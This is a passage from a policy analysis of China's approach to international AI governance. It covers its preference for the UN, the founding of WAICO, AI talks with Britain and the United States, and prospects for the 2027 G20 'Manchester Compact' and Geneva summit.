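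But no official has made that distinction for AI as a whole. Mao was talking about cybersecurity and rebutting an accusation. Sun did not say that only the UN could make universal rules. Fu described a division of work between the UN and WAICO, a Chinese-led organisation, but did not mention the summits. The Action Plan also supports technical standards from the International Telecommunication Union, which is part of the UN, and from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which are not. Standards from these last two bodies can matter to a company as much as a law does.

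A division of labour that left rule-making to the UN would partly explain which summit documents China signed. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but refused the Seoul ministers' plan for common risk thresholds, which, unlike the declaration, could have grown into rules. If Chinese officials saw it that way, their preference for the UN would explain the refusal, but none is known to have given that reason.

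### Is the formula too loose?

One objection is that this reasoning can justify almost any decision. China can call a forum a useful side channel if it joins or a small circle if it stays out, and it decides for itself which description fits.

Chinese officials apply the test of openness unevenly. Guo called the bilateral dialogue with the United States good for the whole world, although it includes no developing country other than China, which counts itself as one. In their joint statement of December 2025, China and France wanted the G20 to be "the premier forum for international economic cooperation", although most countries are not members. But China stayed out of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which several developing countries joined.

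Chinese officials could answer that a "small circle" is a group that holds other countries back, which neither the G20 nor a bilateral dialogue has to do. They have mainly objected to such groups since 2023. This makes their position consistent, but applying it requires judging what a group is for, and governments will disagree about that. One example is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including Argentina, Kazakhstan and Panama, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Brookings Institution in Washington. Its members can call it a partnership open to newcomers, but a Chinese diplomat could still call it a small circle that forces countries to take sides, however many developing countries belong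 to it.

Like China, most governments use several forums at once. The Canadian industry department (ISED)'s *Canada – France Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* records that Canada agreed in 2024 to co-chair the Paris summit's working group on global AI governance, to continue work already under way at the OECD, the UN, the G7 and the G20. The EU joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and addressed the UN Global Dialogue less than two weeks later. Even the United States sent a White House adviser to speak at the Dialogue, although it had opposed the Dialogue's aims at the Security Council. The UN does not ask governments to work only through it either. At a July briefing where Fu Cong also spoke, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said that different initiatives should complement one another, with the UN as "the inclusive home for AI governance".

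That reply answers the charge of hypocrisy better than the charge that China's position is too loose. The United States has no conflict to explain when it prefers smaller groups, because it rejects central control of AI by international bodies. China has publicly ranked the forums, so it is reasonable to ask what the ranking commits it to. Judging by the officials' own words, it commits China to fairly little. China could not easily support a summit that tried to replace the UN Dialogue, or accept worldwide rules on AI and hacking from a group that most countries could not join. In other cases, officials could defend either signing a summit statement or refusing to.

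## Does China's conduct outside the summits match its case for the UN?

China has done a good deal of work on AI at the UN, nearly all of it to help developing countries build and use the technology. But the one AI organisation China has founded is outside the UN, and China has discussed some of the most sensitive security questions directly with the United States. This is consistent with the loose sense in which Chinese officials call the UN the "main channel", although China did its most specific work outside it.

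### At the United Nations

China's biggest UN project on AI is the General Assembly's July 2024 resolution on capacity-building, which means developing the skills, equipment, data and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI. The resolution had 143 co-sponsors, nearly three-quarters of the UN's members, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus. China's delegation gave these details in an October 2024 statement to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言*, and called the resolution the first global consensus document on AI capacity-building.

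China's resolution created no programme for testing frontier models and no common definition of a dangerous one. Those were the main additions in the Seoul ministers' statement, issued about six weeks earlier without China's signature. The American resolution of March 2024, which China co-sponsored, had a wider scope. AGORA's summary of *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024) lists regulation, human rights and data governance alongside capacity-building. So China accepts safety language at the UN, but chose a different subject for its own resolution.

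China followed up on the resolution in September 2024, when it and Zambia held a high-level meeting at the UN. At the meeting, China presented a plan with ten promised "actions" in areas such as infrastructure, training and data. China also told the OPCW that it would take part in the organisation's work on AI for the first time, by sending people to a conference in Morocco. That was a small step, but the OPCW has inspectors and a binding treaty, unlike most forums where governments discuss AI.

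China played a smaller part in creating the UN's scientific panel and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both came from the Global Digital Compact, whose AI provisions appear in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations on how the two would work. China supported the plans, as did many other governments.

At the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, Ambassador Jia Guide spoke on "bridging AI divides". According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he called China an "advocate, promoter, and pioneer in AI capacity building" and asked governments to uphold the UN as the main channel. He also invited them to that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai. The ministry's summary contains no proposal for what the Dialogue should produce.

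Jia's emphasis was typical of governments. The organisers received more than 1,500 submissions, in which governments prioritised capacity-building and most non-government groups prioritised safety, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

Some of China's other UN work has had little substance. When a UN commission on science and technology took up AI in November 2025, the Chinese government's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025) opened with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which was already two years old. In August 2026 the foreign ministry and the UN jointly held a meeting on AI in Xi'an. Afterwards, according to Xinhua's *China, UN co-host dialogue on AI, human development* (2026), the spokesperson Lin Jian said that the attendance of top UN officials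 at AI conferences in China reflected China's support for the UN as the main channel. Their attendance is at least as good evidence that the UN supports Chinese conferences.

### WAICO: rival or complement?

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, as Fudan University recounts. Chinese officials presented it as a "useful supplement" to the UN and said it would support the main channel, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the UN Dialogue opened, and Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

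The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with twelve Asian and ten African countries, according to Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Deutsche Welle, 2026). No major Western democracy signed. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

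Under the agreement, WAICO is an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The word "independent" matters more than the reference to the Charter, because an organization can affirm the Charter's purposes and principles without being part of the UN, as NATO does in its founding treaty.

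WAICO fits awkwardly with the Global AI Governance Initiative's closing line about UN discussions, because China announced the organisation at its own conference and hosted the signing. Chinese officials could reply that WAICO is not the institution they meant in 2023, and that a UN institution could still follow. But China went from proposing WAICO to hosting its signing within a year, while UN members took almost twenty-two months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first Dialogue.

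Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote the Asia Society collection's section on WAICO, sets out two readings:

- **A rival.** China designed WAICO to set standards and make members dependent on it before the UN agrees anything binding. On this view, the absence of major Western democracies is the point.
- **A complement.** WAICO plans to offer developing countries training, computing power and data. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI to do much the same, so the two could work together.

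Graylin thinks the first reading is right about China's intent and the second is right about what WAICO will do. He therefore recommends that Western governments engage with WAICO, for instance as observers, instead of boycotting it.

The evidence so far doesn't settle the matter. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, which would fit either reading. The objectives listed in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), such as wider access to AI services, would also fit both. Guterres's attendance shows that he did not regard WAICO as hostile, but it gave the UN no say in how WAICO works. Another UN official at the Shanghai conference, Golestan Radwan of the UN Environment Programme, was polite but guarded. CGTN's *World AI Conference* quotes her as saying that more cooperation was "definitely needed"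 but that the UN also had "a lot to contribute".

WAICO's conduct over the next year or two should be more informative. Graylin suggests watching its first work programme, any OECD member's application for observer status, and any link with the UN fund. How standards and new Chinese proposals are handled would also be informative.

| What to watch | Sign of a rival | Sign of a complement |
|---|---|---|
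| Standards | WAICO writes its own rules for testing AI and expects members to use them | WAICO helps members apply standards agreed elsewhere |
| Training and computing | Programmes run separately from the UN's | Programmes share money or places with the UN fund |
| Membership | Western applicants meet refusals or special conditions | OECD countries can observe or join on ordinary terms |
| New Chinese proposals | China takes them to WAICO first | China takes them to the UN Dialogue first |

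Standards are probably the best test, because two sets of testing rules would force countries to choose between them, whereas two organisations can both train officials without conflict. When China announced the plan in 2025, Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* described it as a counterweight to Western rule-making that would set standards on safety, ethics and interoperability.

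American policy could also turn WAICO into a rival, whatever China intended. In August 2026 a reporter asked Lin Jian about a reported American plan to send the countries in its AI Opportunity Partnership a letter saying that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives". Lin replied that all countries had the right to choose their partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). WAICO is an obvious candidate for such an initiative, though the question as Xinhua reported it did not name it.

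### Talks with Britain and the United States

China and Britain held an AI dialogue below ministerial level in Beijing on 20 May 2026. Sun Xiaobo, who heads the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, chaired it with Chris Jones, a director at the British Foreign Office. China also sent people from its planning, science and industry ministries and its internet regulator. The two sides discussed AI's opportunities and risks, supported more practical cooperation and agreed to stay in touch on global governance, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). They announced no joint project.

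China's channel with the United States is more important and has been less steady. The first round of talks was held in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is one of the most specific commitments on AI that China has made, and it came from a bilateral meeting. The second round never took place, and the channel stood idle until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

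During that visit the two governments agreed to resume official talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to represent the United States, said they would draw up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. Neither side had fully disclosed the agenda. The dialogue they decided to set up in September 2026 is not yet known to have produced an agreement.

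Such talks can run alongside a main channel. But Bessent also said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". If China and the United States wrote rules together and other governments had to accept them, China would be doing what its officials accuse small circles of doing. There is no sign that China has agreed to such an arrangement.

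### Principle or advantage?

Many suspect that China prefers the UN because it has more support there and because the UN is slow to bind anyone. Graylin describes a similar sceptical view of China's wider offers of cooperation, without naming anyone who holds it. On this view, Beijing gives up little by making the offers, and WAICO puts Chinese standard-setting "under multilateral cover". Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about China's motives but wrong to conclude that the United States should turn the offers down. Kratsios, by contrast, objects to central control of AI by any international body, whatever China's motives.

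China has a great deal of support at the UN, where its resolution had 143 co-sponsors. But the Assembly also adopted the American resolution by consensus, with more than 120 co-sponsors, so the United States could win there too when it tried. China has a clearer advantage on the agenda, because developing countries, which are a majority at the UN, would rather discuss access to AI than the testing of models that few of them can build.

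The UN's slowness explains less of China's preference for it. The AI summits do not bind anyone either, so a government that only wanted to avoid obligations would have no reason to prefer the UN. Slowness would help China if WAICO could set standards in the meantime, as in the first of Graylin's readings, but it is too early to tell whether WAICO will.

The main reply to the suspicion is that many governments without China's interests want the same thing. Brazil, for example, spoke up for the General Assembly in July 2023. It later signed the WAICO agreement, so it evidently saw no conflict between supporting the Assembly and joining another organization.

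Self-interest probably explains part of China's preference, but the same is true of a small African state that wants a vote it would not get at the G7. A better test of principle would be whether China supported a UN proposal that most members backed and that constrained China itself, such as outside inspection of Chinese models. In Shanghai, several of the people Graylin met volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly linked to the UN, though they were not announcing government policy. If Beijing proposed such a standard itself, it would be much harder to suspect that it prefers the UN because the UN is weak.

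### The forums of 2027

Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the year to agree a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. On 30 November 2026, he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching the point of building its own successors with little human involvement (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). The Compact would include human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Britain plans to seek this agreement before it passes its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

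Burnham had already offered Britain as an "honest broker" in September, citing its ties with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using Britain's G20 presidency for this purpose but warns that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Chatham House's earlier *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) was more pessimistic, suggesting that rapid progress might become politically possible only in a crisis.

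China is a member of the G20, so the host does not have to decide whether to invite it, as Britain did at Bletchley. The G20 also works by consensus, which China favours. China may have joined an American-backed G20 text on "flexible" AI governance in September 2026, although the source is a newsletter, Moveable Feed's *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026). A G20 agreement would still fall short of the universal process that China says it wants.

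As of early December 2026, China is not known to have responded to the Compact. The closest statement is Mao Ning's reply on 4 November to the British warning about hacking. Global Times reported that she also said such accusations would damage Britain's "credibility in global cooperation on AI safety governance".

China could accept parts of the Compact fairly easily. Xi told the Shanghai conference in July that AI must always stay under human control. In September the spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of strengthening safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, according to Xinhua. Independent checks would be harder for China to accept if they meant foreign access to Chinese models. Graylin also doubts that proposals about loss of control will get far with Chinese regulators, who mainly worry about information security and content.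 He thinks cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical misuse has better prospects.

The next meeting in the AI summit series will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives prosperity and safe use as the two priorities. The Swiss plan to bring together governments, companies, researchers and civil society, but their announcements do not list the countries invited, so China's invitation is unconfirmed.

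Swiss and Chinese diplomats met in Beijing in June 2026 and discussed cooperation within the UN, particularly in Geneva. The Swiss FDFA's official account, *FDFA state secretary in Beijing for political dialogue between Switzerland and China* (2026), does not mention the AI summit. The second UN Global Dialogue, which China can attend without an invitation, is due in New York the same year as the summit.
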